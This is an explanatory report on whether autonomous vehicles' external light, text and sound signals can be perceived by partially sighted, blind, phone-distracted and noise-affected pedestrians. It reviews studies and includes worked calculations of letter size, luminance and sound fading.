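Colour-blind pedestrians may misread a lamp, but they can still see the car and judge its speed. Pedestrians with poor sight may miss both the lamp and the car's movement, so they have more to gain than most people from a car that signals what it will do, provided they can perceive the signal.

Most people with impaired sight can see something. *Including People with Impairments from the Start* (Colley, Walch and colleagues, 2019) reports that 217 million people worldwide have moderate to severe vision impairment and 36 million are blind. What partially sighted pedestrians get from a visual signal depends on which part of their sight they have lost.

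### From a blur to nothing at all

A totally blind pedestrian gets nothing from a light band, a text display or a road projection. Many blind people can tell light from dark, so they might notice headlights at night. In daylight, a lamp on a bumper adds too little light to the scene to help them.

Low acuity blurs fine detail. It affects a light band least, because a lamp can be visible even when it is too small for the eye to make out its shape, as a star is. A pedestrian with low acuity could probably see a pulsing band as a smudge that brightens and dims. They might also recognise a large projected shape, but text would be very hard to read.

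A pedestrian with visual field loss cannot see part of the scene. In macular degeneration, the missing part is usually the centre, which people use for reading. A blind spot 10 degrees across covers nearly 9 metres at a distance of 50 metres, so the whole car can vanish when the pedestrian looks straight at it. Pedestrians can learn to look slightly to one side, but they see less detail away from the centre of their vision. They may still notice a pulsing band of light, but a word on the grille is much harder to read.

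Glaucoma and retinitis pigmentosa usually damage the edges of the visual field first. A pedestrian left with a central field 10 degrees wide may read a display well once he has found it. At 50 metres that field takes in the whole car, but at 10 metres it is about 1.75 metres wide, roughly the width of the car. *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a projection that extends up to 10 metres in front of the car. This pedestrian would have to look away from the car to follow the projection along the road.

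People who have lost contrast sensitivity cannot see pale or washed-out things, even large ones. This affects projected signals most. Suppose a projector adds 500 lux to a patch of road. On an overcast day, with about 10,000 lux falling on the whole road, the patch is 5% brighter than its surroundings. A person with good sight can see it, because they can detect large shapes at a contrast of 1 or 2%, but someone who needs 10% cannot. In full sun, at around 100,000 lux, the difference falls to 0.5% and almost nobody can see the projection.

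Light bands and illuminated letters are easier to see because they can be much brighter than the bodywork around them. Their main weakness is glare. A cataract scatters light inside the eye, so headlights can spread a haze over a lamp mounted beside them.

Many people have several of these losses at once, and they may disagree about which signal is easiest to see. In her master's thesis, *An Inclusive Design Approach to Integrating an External Human Machine Interface*, Roksic (2021) asked 27 people with varying vision impairments about the visual part of a car's interface, and they preferred yellow and blue. Those colours also suit most colour-blind people, but using a preferred colour does not make small letters readable.

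### How large would the letters have to be?

Standard acuity, written 6/6 or 20/20, is the ability to read a letter that spans 5 minutes of arc, or one twelfth of a degree. The height of such a letter is the viewing distance multiplied by the tangent of that angle, which is about 0.00145. At 50 metres, the letter is 7.3 centimetres high.

A person with 6/60 vision has one tenth of standard acuity. He has to stand 6 metres from a letter that others can read from 60, so he needs letters ten times as tall:

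| Acuity | Letter height at 50 m | At 30 m | At 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6/6 (standard) | 7 cm | 4 cm | 1.5 cm |
| 6/18 | 22 cm | 13 cm | 4 cm |
| 6/60 | 73 cm | 44 cm | 15 cm |
| 3/60 | 145 cm | 87 cm | 29 cm |

A letter 73 centimetres tall will not fit on a car's grille. If each letter were three fifths as wide as it is tall, the word "STOPPING" would be 3.5 metres across, nearly twice the width of the car.

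These sizes are also minimums, which assume a sharp black-and-white letter and a reader with time to work it out. Lee and colleagues cited a minimum of 15 centimetres at 30 metres, more than three times the theoretical limit for standard acuity. With the same margin, a person with 6/60 vision would need letters 1.5 metres tall at that distance, about the height of the car.

A big display could still help some people at close range. On a panel 1.5 metres wide, which would take up most of the car's front, the word "STOPPING" could have letters about 31 centimetres tall. A pedestrian with 6/60 vision could just read them from 21 metres. A car braking gently to stop in front of him would still be doing 40 km/h at that point, so he could get the message 3.7 seconds before it stopped.

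A shorter word can be shown in larger letters but may be harder to interpret. "STOP" is half as long as "STOPPING", but a pedestrian could take it as an order to stop. Brill and colleagues describe a video study in which participants read ambiguous messages such as "STOP" and "GO" as instructions to themselves.

### Crossing by ear

Blind pedestrians already rely on traffic noise to cross roads. Orientation and mobility instructors, who teach blind people to travel independently, train them to use it at different kinds of crossing.

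At a junction with traffic lights, a blind pedestrian listens for the cars waiting on the street beside him. When their light turns green, they move off together, and the cars on the street he wants to cross should be stopped at a red light. He starts crossing when he hears the cars beside him move, and uses their sound to keep a straight line. Some crossings also have an audible signal, and Polis' *Finding the Way* explains that it helps people both to cross safely and to work out where they are. A guide dog may refuse to walk in front of a car, but its owner decides when to start.

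At a street without traffic lights, a blind pedestrian usually waits for quiet before crossing. This works only if they can hear every car that could reach them before they get across. *Exploring the Impacts of Background Noise on Auditory Stimuli of Audio-Visual eHMIs* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated two-lane road 6.8 metres wide, which is typical of a city street. Crossing it at 1.2 metres per second takes 5.7 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 79 metres. If the pedestrian can hear a car only from 50 metres away, the street may sound quiet when it is not safe to cross.

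Roundabouts take away most of the cues a blind pedestrian relies on. Traffic does not stop and surge together, the circulating cars make a steady noise, and he can't easily hear whether a car is about to leave at the exit he is crossing or carry on round. In *Blind and Sighted Pedestrians' Judgments of Gaps in Traffic at Roundabouts*, Guth, Ashmead and colleagues (2005) asked six totally blind and six sighted adults at three roundabouts to judge whether each gap was long enough to reach the island in the middle of the road. The blind participants were nearly 2.5 times less likely to judge correctly, missed more usable gaps and took longer to recognise the ones they did detect. The differences were significant only at the two busier roundabouts, so judging gaps by ear seems to work reasonably well in light traffic.

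In *Street Crossing by Sighted and Blind Pedestrians at a Modern Roundabout* (2005), the same researchers had six blind and six sighted people cross at a two-lane roundabout, which is riskier than judging gaps from the kerb. The blind participants waited about three times as long as the sighted ones. The researchers considered about 6% of the blind participants' attempts dangerous enough to need someone to intervene, compared with none of the sighted participants' attempts. At that rate, a person who crossed there twice a day would make a dangerous attempt roughly every eight days. The 6% is a rough figure because it comes from only six blind people at one roundabout, but even a quarter of that rate would be alarming.

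### A car that stops without a sound

Electric cars make this method less reliable. In their 2019 review, Colley and colleagues cite an experiment by Robart and Rosenblum in which both blind and sighted listeners located quiet hybrid cars much later than ordinary ones. The difference matters most at low speed, because at higher speeds the tyres make most of the noise. The compulsory warning sound (AVAS) helps, though street noise can drown it out.

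A Japanese study, *Verification of effectiveness of Road Vibration Troughs*, examines devices in the pavement that vibrate to tell visually impaired and deafblind pedestrians what the signal is showing. Deafblind people cannot use a lamp or a voice, so vibration underfoot may be one of the few signals that can reach them.

When a driverless car gives way, a pedestrian who can't see the car has to hear that it has stopped. Most discussion of quiet cars is instead about pedestrians failing to hear them coming. With a petrol car, the pedestrian can listen for the engine dropping to a steady idle in front of him. An electric car has no idling engine, and European rules require its warning sound only while it is moving.

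In their simulation of background noise, Xu and colleagues set tyre noise at 62 decibels at 50 km/h and 50 decibels at about 20 km/h, with none once the car stopped. Below 20 km/h they added a BMW warning sound of about 64 decibels, which continued after the car stopped. A real electric car may make no sound once it stops, and a blind pedestrian who hears it fade away cannot tell whether it has stopped for him, turned into a side street or pulled up 40 metres short to let someone out. If he waits to be sure, the car also waits, and its software may eventually classify him as not wanting to cross. The car could then pull away just as he decides to go.

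Most pedestrians can see whether a car has stopped, so an added signal confirms what they already know. This includes deaf pedestrians, and Brill and colleagues point out that people who can't hear a car's signals still get information from its movement. For a blind pedestrian, an added signal may be the only clear evidence that a silent car has stopped.

### Designs that leave blind people out

Most designs published by 2019 included no signal that a blind pedestrian could perceive. A review that year by Colley and colleagues covered 29 publications on how driverless cars could communicate with pedestrians. Nineteen of them, over 65%, proposed only visual signals. Seven combined light and sound, one combined light and touch, and two papers by Mahadevan's group combined light, sound and touch.

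The review also checked whether each design gave its essential information in every channel it used. Adding a loudspeaker does little for a blind pedestrian if the important part of the message appears only on the screen. Of the 29 designs, 22 passed, but 19 of those were visual-only and passed automatically because they had only one channel. Just three publications, about 10%, proposed a design that gave the same essential information in sound as it did visually.

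Nine of the 29 publications mentioned accessibility or impairment, but none set out to design for disabled people. Colley and colleagues also spoke by conference call with two visually impaired representatives of blind people's groups. Both wanted designers to involve them from the start and preferred electric cars to sound like real engines. Two people can't speak for all blind pedestrians, but their preference makes sense because they have learnt to interpret engine noise.

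Street designers also tend to rely on sight. *In My Way* (2025), a report by the British charity the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), says that the usual design philosophy "remains rooted in visual cues" and that planners often judge a street's legibility only by what people can see. It adds that, without training, planners and engineers are unlikely to know how blind people make journeys on foot.

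### "Cross" or "I'm stopping, you can cross"?

After the review, the researchers ran a study that involved more blind and partially sighted people, *Towards Inclusive External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Pedestrians with Vision Impairments* (Colley, Walch and colleagues, 2020). It began with a workshop in which six visually impaired people discussed their problems in traffic and compared signals that other researchers had proposed. They preferred speech to the other sounds. The discussion also raised the questions of how many cars should speak and how much each should say.

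The researchers then tested both questions in virtual reality with 33 people, eight of whom had impaired vision. They compared a short message, "Cross", with a longer one, "I'm stopping, you can cross", and varied whether one car or all the relevant cars played the message.

The longer message, "I'm stopping, you can cross", reduced participants' mental load. A pedestrian who hears only "Cross" has to work out who is speaking, why it is safe and whether the car has stopped yet, and the longer message answers some of those questions. However, it takes longer to hear, and Brill and colleagues note that listeners can fully understand speech only once all the words are out. "Cross" takes about half a second to say and the longer message about two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres. The extra second and a half matters little if the car starts speaking when it begins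 to brake.

Participants also found the task less demanding, and trusted and understood the cars more, when all the relevant cars spoke. This is some evidence against the "cacophony" that Mahadevan's participants had feared, although they had imagined a street full of talking cars, while Colley's participants heard a few, each telling them about traffic they had to deal with anyway. A voice from each lane is useful to someone who cannot see either lane, but a dozen voices at a busy junction could still be too many.

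The study had only eight visually impaired participants, so it could detect only large differences between them and the sighted participants. Participants were also in no danger and did not have to pick out the words from real traffic noise. The results reasonably support choosing speech over an unexplained chime, but they are much weaker evidence that blind people would cross more safely.

### Passengers first, pedestrians second

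More recent studies have involved blind people in designing driverless cars, often as passengers. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) describes six focus groups, held on the road and in a laboratory, in which 16 blind and partially sighted people discussed what they would need during a journey.

*Light My Way* (2025) is about getting out of the car, which is closer to the pedestrian's problem because the passenger has to step into a street he cannot see. After a workshop with five blind and visually impaired people, the researchers built PATHFINDER, an interface that used light, sound and touch. They tested it with 16 people against a version that used sound alone. PATHFINDER reduced mental demand, and participants felt safe with it in both the city and the countryside, whereas with sound alone they felt less safe in the city. This suggests that even people who depend heavily on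 hearing may want more than sound on a busy street, including light if they have some sight.

Blind people's organisations have also tended to discuss driverless cars as transport. Bennett, Vijaygopal and Kottasz, who studied blind people's attitudes to the cars, found that reports and articles, including one from RNIB in 2016, typically assumed that blind people would welcome them. The expected benefits included jobs, leisure and door-to-door travel without help. These benefits are large for people who cannot drive, but they go to passengers, while the risk from a silent car falls on pedestrians crossing in front of it. Organisations have addressed that risk in electric cars. In the United States, the National Federation of the Blind campaigned for the law that made quiet cars emit a warning sound.

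### Is it safe to tell a blind person to cross?

Suppose a driverless car stops in the near lane of a 6.8-metre-wide road and a recorded voice says "cross". A blind pedestrian who obeys will take nearly six seconds to reach the other side. The advice is safe only if no vehicle in the far lane reaches them in that time. If traffic there is moving at 50 km/h, that requires about 79 metres of clear road, or 118 metres if they walk at 0.8 metres per second, feeling their way with a cane.

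Sighted people also neglect the other lanes when a car invites them across. In a virtual-reality experiment that Brill and colleagues describe, the written messages "After you" and "I will stop" made participants careless about checking the surrounding traffic, even though the second only states what the car will do. The British Highway Code tells human drivers not to invite pedestrians across.

A sighted pedestrian halfway across the road can glance sideways and stop if another car is coming. A blind pedestrian has to listen for other cars over the one that has just given him a spoken instruction, which is the nearest source of sound and may mask the sound of a quieter car behind it. A wrong instruction therefore puts him at greater risk than the people in that experiment, and he is less able to notice the mistake in time.

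A spoken message may also be meant for someone else, a problem that *The Future of Pedestrian Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2019) raises for written messages. A loudspeaker makes this worse because people can hear it without facing the car. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran and Parker, 2024) reviewed 54 papers and ranked unclear recipients, the safety of other lanes and information overload as the three most pressing problems.

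Cars could coordinate their signals to pedestrians. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested coordinated visual signals in virtual reality with 32 people. Participants felt safer and crossed more cautiously, although red lights confused some. A spoken version could say "cross" only once the cars in every lane had confirmed that they were stopping.

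That would work on a street where every vehicle is connected. On today's streets, a human-driven van or a cyclist would not be, and a blind pedestrian cannot tell an empty lane from one where an unconnected vehicle is approaching. The stopped car could use its own sensors to monitor the far lane, but a parked lorry or a bend may block their view well short of 79 metres.

A state message that also names the lane, such as "Car stopped, near lane", would be safer. The pedestrian would know that the silent car is standing still, but would still have to listen for other traffic. Colley's comparison doesn't show whether such a message would be as easy to use as "I'm stopping, you can cross", because both of its messages told people to cross. Testing "I'm stopping" on its own, with blind participants and a second car in the far lane, would show how much of the benefit came from the description rather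 than the permission.

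## Why do pedestrians who see well still miss visual signals?

A pedestrian with good eyesight can miss a car's signal because she is looking at her phone, or because she is thinking about something else when she looks at the car. Low sun or a parked van may also hide the signal from her.

### How many pedestrians are looking at a phone?

The largest recent count, *Erhebung der Nutzungshäufigkeit von Smartphones im Pkw-, Rad- und Fußverkehr 2024* (La Guardia, Funk and colleagues, 2026), covered 49,724 pedestrians in 14 German municipalities between April and September 2024. When observed, 7.8% were actively using a phone or other device, up from 7.4% in 2022. Rates were higher among pedestrians under 25, those walking alone, and those at crossing places with a divider in the middle of the road but no traffic lights, where a signal from a driverless car would be most useful.

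Other counts are higher, partly because researchers define phone use differently. In *Distractions or long waits?* (Miladi, Waygood and colleagues, 2025), trained students watched 4,711 pedestrians at 24 junctions with traffic lights in Montreal and Quebec City in 2019 and 2020. About 12 to 13% had a phone in their hand before crossing, but only 3.5 to 6% looked at a device. New York City's transport department (NYC DOT) puts the share of people distracted by a phone while crossing at 9 to 13%.

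Phone users seem to compensate for some of the risk. Miladi and colleagues found that pedestrians holding a phone were less likely than others to start crossing on red. In New York, only 0.2% of reports on pedestrian deaths mention electronic distraction, according to NYC DOT's *Distraction Shouldn't Be Deadly*. Police often can't tell what a pedestrian was doing before being killed, but even if the reports missed nine cases out of ten, the true share would be only 2%. Phone users are also younger than average, and probably better able to get out of a car's way. Phone use is therefore a good reason to expect pedestrians to miss signals, but weaker evidence that many will die as a result.

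### Where do pedestrians look?

When a pedestrian faces across the road, a car approaching from the side is near the edge of her field of view. If she stands 3 metres from its path and the car is 30 metres away, it is about 84 degrees to one side. It is still near the edge if she looks down at a phone. She may notice something moving, but she cannot read a word or recognise a symbol without turning her head.

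Many people don't turn their heads even when they have no phone. Miladi and colleagues found that 37% of pedestrians in Montreal and 47% in Quebec City looked at traffic before crossing. These pedestrians had traffic lights to rely on, and those who looked were over four times more likely to cross illegally, probably because they were looking for a gap. More people would presumably look on a street without traffic lights.

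*Response of Vulnerable Road Users to Visual Information from Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes a field test in a space shared by vehicles and pedestrians, where a driverless vehicle carried a screen that showed images such as a red signal or a pair of closed eyes. Of 135 pedestrians, 92 looked at the screen and 43 never looked at the vehicle. Those who looked at the screen were more likely to cross in front of the vehicle, whatever the screen showed. Many seem to have looked to check on the vehicle rather than to read the message.

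Eye-tracking also suggests that a display gets a small share of people's attention. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross a virtual street with two lanes of cars, some with text displays, driving four seconds apart at 14.4 km/h. Participants waited 11.5 seconds on average before crossing and spent 7.5 of those seconds looking at the cars in the near lane. Only about 16% of their gaze at those cars went to the display, although the researchers had told them to pay attention to it. That average seems to include the third of trials in which the near cars had no display, so the share was probably closer to a quarter when they did.

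### Looking without noticing

People can look at an object and fail to notice it because their attention is on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. The eye receives the image normally, but the brain processes only part of it in enough detail for the person to notice, and gives priority to what matters for the current task.

In 2010, the psychologist Ira Hyman and his colleagues had a clown ride a unicycle around a university square and asked people who had just walked through whether they had seen him. About half of those walking alone without a device said yes, compared with a quarter of those talking on a phone. Since the callers' eyes were free, their lower rate suggests that the conversation took up their attention. A light band on a bumper is much less striking than a clown, although a pedestrian about to cross has more reason to look at a car.

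Pedestrians can also miss a signal because they are watching the car itself. Those judging the distance to the bumper may pay no attention to a lamp mounted on it, particularly if they have never seen such a lamp before or don't know that it means anything.

### What happens when a phone user meets a signalling car?

Most experiments test an attentive person and a single car. In *Interaction Effects of Pedestrian Behavior, Smartphone Distraction and External Communication*, Lanzer, Koniakowsky and colleagues (2023) added a phone task and other people crossing, both common complications. Their 115 participants, mostly students, wore virtual-reality headsets and crossed a simulated two-lane street 6.5 metres wide. Each person crossed eight times, once for every combination of phone or no phone, other pedestrians or none, and light band on or off.

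Driverless cars passed at about 30 km/h with gaps of roughly three seconds, too short to cross safely. After 28 seconds, a car from the left slowed to a stop, and the next car from the right was 14 seconds away. When the light bands were on, a moving car showed yellow dots travelling outwards, and a stopping car flashed turquoise. The researchers had explained both signals beforehand. In the trials with other pedestrians, a group of three set off one second before the car stopped.

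The phone task was a simple memory test. A new letter appeared on a virtual phone every three seconds, and the participant pressed a button to show whether it matched the previous one. The task continued until she reached the other side.

The light band and the group of pedestrians helped different people:

| Cue | Effect on attentive participants | Effect on participants using the phone |
|---|---|---|
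| Light band | Crossed slightly faster, felt safer and found crossing less demanding | None of these benefits |
| Other people crossing | No change in how safe or demanding it felt | Felt safer and found crossing less demanding |

Participants started crossing only slightly earlier when the light band was on, with or without the phone. The regression results imply that the band brought the first step forward by about 0.08 seconds. Seeing other people cross brought it forward by about 0.18 seconds, while the phone delayed it by about 0.36 seconds. On average, participants stepped out 1.74 seconds after the car stopped when they saw the light and a group crossing and had no phone, and after 2.31 seconds when they had a phone but neither the light nor the group.

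The 59 participants with usable eye-tracking data spent 54% of their time on the pavement looking at traffic when there was no phone, light or group. This fell to 18% with the phone and the group. Participants glanced at the car that stopped for them only about 1.4 to 2 times on average, for between 3 and 9% of their viewing time, although it was in view for only part of the wait.

The light bands did attract some attention from phone users, who spent about two percentage points more of their time looking at traffic when the bands were on and made slightly more mistakes in the phone task. Lanzer and colleagues suggest that distracted people either failed to see the signal or had too little mental capacity left to use it. The extra time spent looking at traffic favours the second explanation for at least some participants, but they may not have looked at the turquoise band on the right car.

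When nobody else was crossing, participants looked longer at the stopping car if its light was on, but this effect disappeared when the group crossed. One participant explained that "when the group was crossing, I knew I could also cross". Following others is an efficient way to decide while using a phone, but the people in front may have misjudged the traffic, or may get across in time when someone behind them does not.

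The experiment may slightly overstate how much phones interfere with signals, because participants could not pause the task as someone writing a text message can. On the other hand, they knew what the lights meant and that a safe gap would come. The light also added little information once the car had visibly stopped. The results are good evidence that a light band helps pedestrians less when they are busy, but they don't show that every visual signal would fail in the same way.

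### Sun, fog and darkness

Other pedestrians look for the signal and can't see it. Tran and colleagues counted only 13 papers on visibility, a category that covers lighting, blind spots and the angle of approach. Few researchers have measured how far away people can see these signals, but simple calculations give a rough idea.

In full sun, a white bumper can have a luminance (the brightness of a surface as the eye sees it) of about 25,000 candela per square metre. Suppose an LED strip 1.5 metres long and 2 centimetres high emits 300 candela towards the pedestrian. Its luminance is 10,000 candela per square metre, so it is dimmer than the white paint. A small lamp of the same intensity would be much easier to see because it concentrates the light, and a black surround would make either one easier to see. Glare can still hide both. A glossy lamp cover reflects about 4% of the sunlight that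 hits it, and the reflected image of the sun is thousands of times brighter than the strip.

It takes far more light to attract someone's attention than to be visible to someone who is already looking. By a rule of thumb from signal lighting, a person who knows where to look can see a small light by day if it delivers about a thousandth of a lux to the eye. A light that has to attract someone who is not searching for it needs 100 to 1,000 times as much. The light reaching the eye falls with the square of the distance, which gives these ranges in clear air:

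| Lamp intensity | Visible to someone looking for it | Likely to attract someone who isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50 candela | About 220 m | About 7 to 22 m |
| 300 candela | About 550 m | About 17 to 55 m |

These intensities are the daytime limits in the draft specification for marker lamps. A car braking gently from 50 km/h needs 32 metres to stop, so an inattentive pedestrian would probably notice the weaker lamp only after the car had begun to slow. The figures are rough and apply only if the lamp is in her field of view.

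When fog cuts visibility to 100 metres, only about a fifth of a lamp's light gets through 50 metres of it. Rain blocks much less light, but it leaves drops and dirt on the lamp, and a hood or umbrella may block a pedestrian's view. At night a light band stands out well against a dark car, though nearby headlights can make displayed text hard to read. Darkness also makes the car's speed and distance harder to judge, so a signal may be more useful at night than by day.

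### Signals hidden by angles and parked cars

A lamp on the front of a car faces a waiting pedestrian almost directly until the car is close. If she stands 3 metres to one side of the lamp's path, she sees it 6 degrees off-centre when the car is 30 metres away and 31 degrees off-centre when it is 5 metres away. The angle matters more when a car is turning out of a side street, because its front may point away from her until the last moment. A band of light around the whole car avoids this problem.

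Parked vehicles are a more serious problem. If a van 2 metres wide is parked one metre to the left of a pedestrian at the kerb, he can't see the front of a car coming from that side until it is about 2 metres away. At 30 km/h, the car covers that distance in a quarter of a second. He has to step out to the edge of the van to see any signal, and by then he is almost in the car's path. Adults can often see over an ordinary parked car, but children and wheelchair users usually can't.

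*Increasing Pedestrian Safety Using External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles for Signalling Hazards* (Colley, Li and Rukzio, 2021) proposes that parked driverless cars keep their sensors on and warn pedestrians about approaching traffic, including human-driven cars. In a virtual-reality test with 20 people, the warning appeared either on the parked car or on the pavement five seconds before a vehicle arrived. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h is about 70 metres away at that point.

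The warning caught participants' attention. They preferred it on the car and trusted it slightly more there, rating their trust 3.20 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.98 for the pavement. But the researchers saw signs that people trusted the system too much, which could be dangerous if its battery ran down. A pedestrian who has learnt to rely on such warnings may take a dark display to mean the road is clear.

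### Would a brighter or flashing signal win attention back?

Making a lamp brighter has limited effect, because doubling the distance at which it attracts attention takes four times the intensity. Flashing is more efficient, since people notice changes at the edge of their vision better than steady lights. Colley and colleagues report that lights flashing 4 to 8 times per second attract the most attention. They chose 2 flashes per second for their own warning to avoid distracting people too much from the traffic.

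In a two-lane experiment by Ye and colleagues, displays that did not flash still increased participants' mental load and drew their eyes to cars in the lane that did not concern them at that moment. State messages such as "Braking" held people's gaze longer than instructions such as "Walk", but the instructions misled more people when they came from a yielding car in the other lane. A more eye-catching "Walk" could therefore cause more dangerous mistakes by drawing attention to the wrong car.

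A driverless car could reserve strong signals for distracted pedestrians, but it would first have to recognise who is distracted. *Detecting Phone-Induced Pedestrian Distraction via a Multimodal Fusion Transformer* (2026) explains that phones are small and people's bodies often hide them from a camera. The software it describes compares pairs of images and sorts pedestrians into those looking at a phone, those on a call and those doing neither.

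Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because most pedestrians are not using a phone. Suppose it correctly identifies 90% of phone users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. At the German rate of phone use, 78 of every 1,000 pedestrians would be using a phone. The detector would flag about 70 of them and 46 other people, so 40% of its alerts would go to people not using a phone. Many of the 70 phone users would be walking along the pavement and not planning to cross. If cars flashed at everyone the detector flagged, pedestrians would soon learn to ignore the flashing.

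### Lights in the pavement

Another option is to put the signal near where phone users are looking. A light in the ground 3 metres ahead is about 28 degrees below eye level, and a person reading a phone may be looking down at about 40 degrees. The light is then about 12 degrees from the screen, while an approaching car may be more than 80 degrees away.

Larue, Watling and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the safety of distracted pedestrians with in-ground flashing lights*, tested yellow lights set in the path at a pedestrian railway crossing in New Plymouth, New Zealand. The lights flashed for 10 seconds whenever someone approached, whether or not a train was coming, to remind people to look. In daylight, 34 adults wearing eye trackers walked over the crossing undistracted, while doing a word task on a phone screen, or while doing the same task through earphones. For comparison, the researchers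 covered the lights with mats on half of the walks.

Participants detected the lights about 95% of the time, whether or not they were distracted. But when they were looking at the phone, 10% of the detections came only as they stepped into the rail corridor, which would be too late if a train were close.

The lights also led people using the phone screen to check for trains more often. Without the lights, participants checked on 80% of walks when undistracted but only 70% when using the phone screen. With the lights, phone-screen users checked on 77% of walks. People doing the audio task checked on 78% of walks with or without the lights.

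The detection rate is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, because the researchers had asked participants to say "light" as soon as they saw the flashing, and people who expect a signal are much less prone to inattentional blindness. The change in checking for trains is better evidence, but looking out for warning lights may also remind people of trains.

Pedestrians may also learn to ignore a signal that is usually a false alarm. The crossing had about 130 pedestrians and four trains a day, so nearly every flash occurred with no train nearby. The lights had been there for only two months, and regular users might stop responding after a year. Lights that came on only for an approaching vehicle would give fewer false alarms. At a road junction, the city can connect these lights to the traffic lights, but on an ordinary street they would need information from every car, including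 those with human drivers.

Cities could also use other channels to reach phone users. Tala Alsharif, who co-authored the research described in the University of British Columbia's *Texting while walking puts pedestrians in danger* (2024), suggests audio signals that tell pedestrians when to cross, or notifications on the phone itself. A sound can reach someone who is looking the wrong way, if she can hear it over the traffic.

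## Can a pedestrian hear the signal in street noise?

Whether a pedestrian can hear a car's signal over traffic, building work and voices depends mostly on how far away the car is and how much of the street noise is at the same pitch as the signal.

### How a sound fades with distance

Engineers measure sound levels in decibels (dB). An increase of 3 dB doubles the power, and an increase of 10 dB multiplies it by ten, which most people hear as roughly twice as loud. Vehicle rules usually use dB(A), a version that gives less weight to very low and very high pitches because people hear them poorly.

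Sound from a small source in the open spreads over a growing area. At twice the distance, the same power covers four times the area, so the level falls by 10 × log₁₀(4), or about 6 dB. A loudspeaker that produces 65 dB at 2 metres, a little louder than ordinary conversation, fades like this:

| Distance | Level | Compared with a 58 dB street | Compared with a 70 dB street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 65 dB | 7 dB above | 5 dB below |
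| 4 m | 59 dB | 1 dB above | 11 dB below |
| 8 m | 53 dB | 5 dB below | 17 dB below |
| 16 m | 47 dB | 11 dB below | 23 dB below |

Xu and colleagues simulated street noise at 58 dB, for a quiet part of a city, and at 70 dB, for a market beside a building site. On the quieter street, the loudspeaker's signal falls to the level of the noise at about 4.5 metres. On the louder street, it is already below the noise at 2 metres.

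The pedestrian needs the message while the car is further away than that. A car braking gently from 50 km/h is still doing 35 km/h when it is 16 metres and 3.3 seconds from stopping. A message at that moment would be much quieter than the noise on either street, and she would not hear it easily until the car had almost stopped.

Sound from a real car fades slightly more slowly with distance than this calculation predicts, because a car is larger than a small loudspeaker and the road reflects some of the sound. UNECE's *Regulation No 138* (2017), the United Nations rule on quiet vehicles, equates 75 dB at 2 metres with 66 dB at 7.5 metres, where the formula gives 63.5 dB. If the level kept falling at the regulation's slower rate, the loudspeaker would produce about 51 dB at 16 metres instead of 47, still 7 dB below the noise of the quieter street.

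Making the signal louder is a poor solution. For it to match 70 dB street noise at 16 metres, the loudspeaker would have to produce 88 dB at 2 metres. Xu and colleagues kept their sounds below 85 dB because louder ones can damage hearing. They also note that transport already exposes more than 20% of Europeans to harmful levels of noise. A car could measure the noise around it and raise the volume only on loud streets, but the people closest to it would still hear a much louder signal than they needed.

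### Why pitch matters as well as volume

Masking occurs when one sound hides another that overlaps it in time and pitch. Different parts of the inner ear respond to different pitches, so the ear in effect sorts sound into about two dozen overlapping bands. Noise masks a signal mainly when both fall in the same band.

The total noise level can therefore be misleading. Suppose the 70 dB street has noise spread evenly over 20 bands, which puts about 57 dB in each. A bell with a single clear note reaches a pedestrian 4 metres away at 59 dB. This is slightly stronger than the noise in the bell's band, so she can probably hear it. Then a worker starts hammering on metal, and half the noise's power moves into the bell's band while the total stays at 70 dB. That band now has 67 dB of noise, and she can no longer hear the bell from the same distance.

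Speech covers many frequency bands, so a single noise rarely hides all of it but can hide parts of words, especially consonants such as "s", "t" and "p", which are weaker and higher-pitched than vowels. Loud low-pitched noise, such as a lorry's engine, masks higher sounds more than high-pitched noise masks lower ones.

Sound designers sometimes compare a car's sound with the surrounding noise in each frequency band, as *Acoustical and behavioral heuristics for fast interactive sound design* does. The paper also describes an experiment in which 50 people heard a different scene in each ear and indicated which one had caught their attention. Events tended to attract more attention when the loudness had changed more just before them (a correlation of 0.44). A bell that starts suddenly should therefore attract more attention than a continuous hum of the same level, but so should other sudden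 street noises, such as a dropped scaffolding pole.

Street noise can drown out ordinary cars too. *Effect of Environmental Noise, Distance and Warning Sound on Pedestrians’ Auditory Detectability* summarises an experiment by Grosse and colleagues in which listeners sometimes could not hear a combustion-engine car in background noise of 67 dB(A). In another experiment, by Mendonça and colleagues, the road surface, vehicle type and background noise all affected whether people detected an approaching vehicle. An electric car on a low-noise surface may be the most dangerous combination.

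### A bell and a voice on a noisy street

Only 29% of studies of external interfaces have included environmental noise, according to a review that Xu and colleagues cite, and those studies mostly used it to make the simulation realistic. Xu and colleagues instead tested how noise affects a signal. They recruited 25 hearing people and 11 deaf or hard-of-hearing people, who all wore hearing aids or implants during the experiment.

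Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and used a platform that let them walk in place. Driverless cars passed in the near lane at 40 to 50 km/h, less than three seconds apart. One gave way after the participant reached the edge of the road, and the far lane was empty by then.

The car that gave way always had the same visual signal: a cyan light strip that pulsed as it slowed, and a display that changed from "STOPPING" to "STOPPED". The researchers tested three versions of the sound. In the first, participants heard only the tyres and the car's artificial hum. The second added a bell, and in the third a synthetic female voice said "I'm stopping" and then "I'm stopped". The bell and the voice both averaged about 65 dB at 2 metres, the same as the loudspeaker in the table above.

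Each participant crossed twice with every sound on both the quiet and the loud street, making 432 crossings in all. Noise made the experience worse on average:

| Rating | Quiet street | Loud street |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.55 |
| Mental workload (21-point scale, lower is easier) | 4.44 | 5.78 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small, at about 4 to 7% of each scale's length. They don't necessarily mean that participants had trouble hearing the signal, because standing beside a building site is unpleasant anyway.

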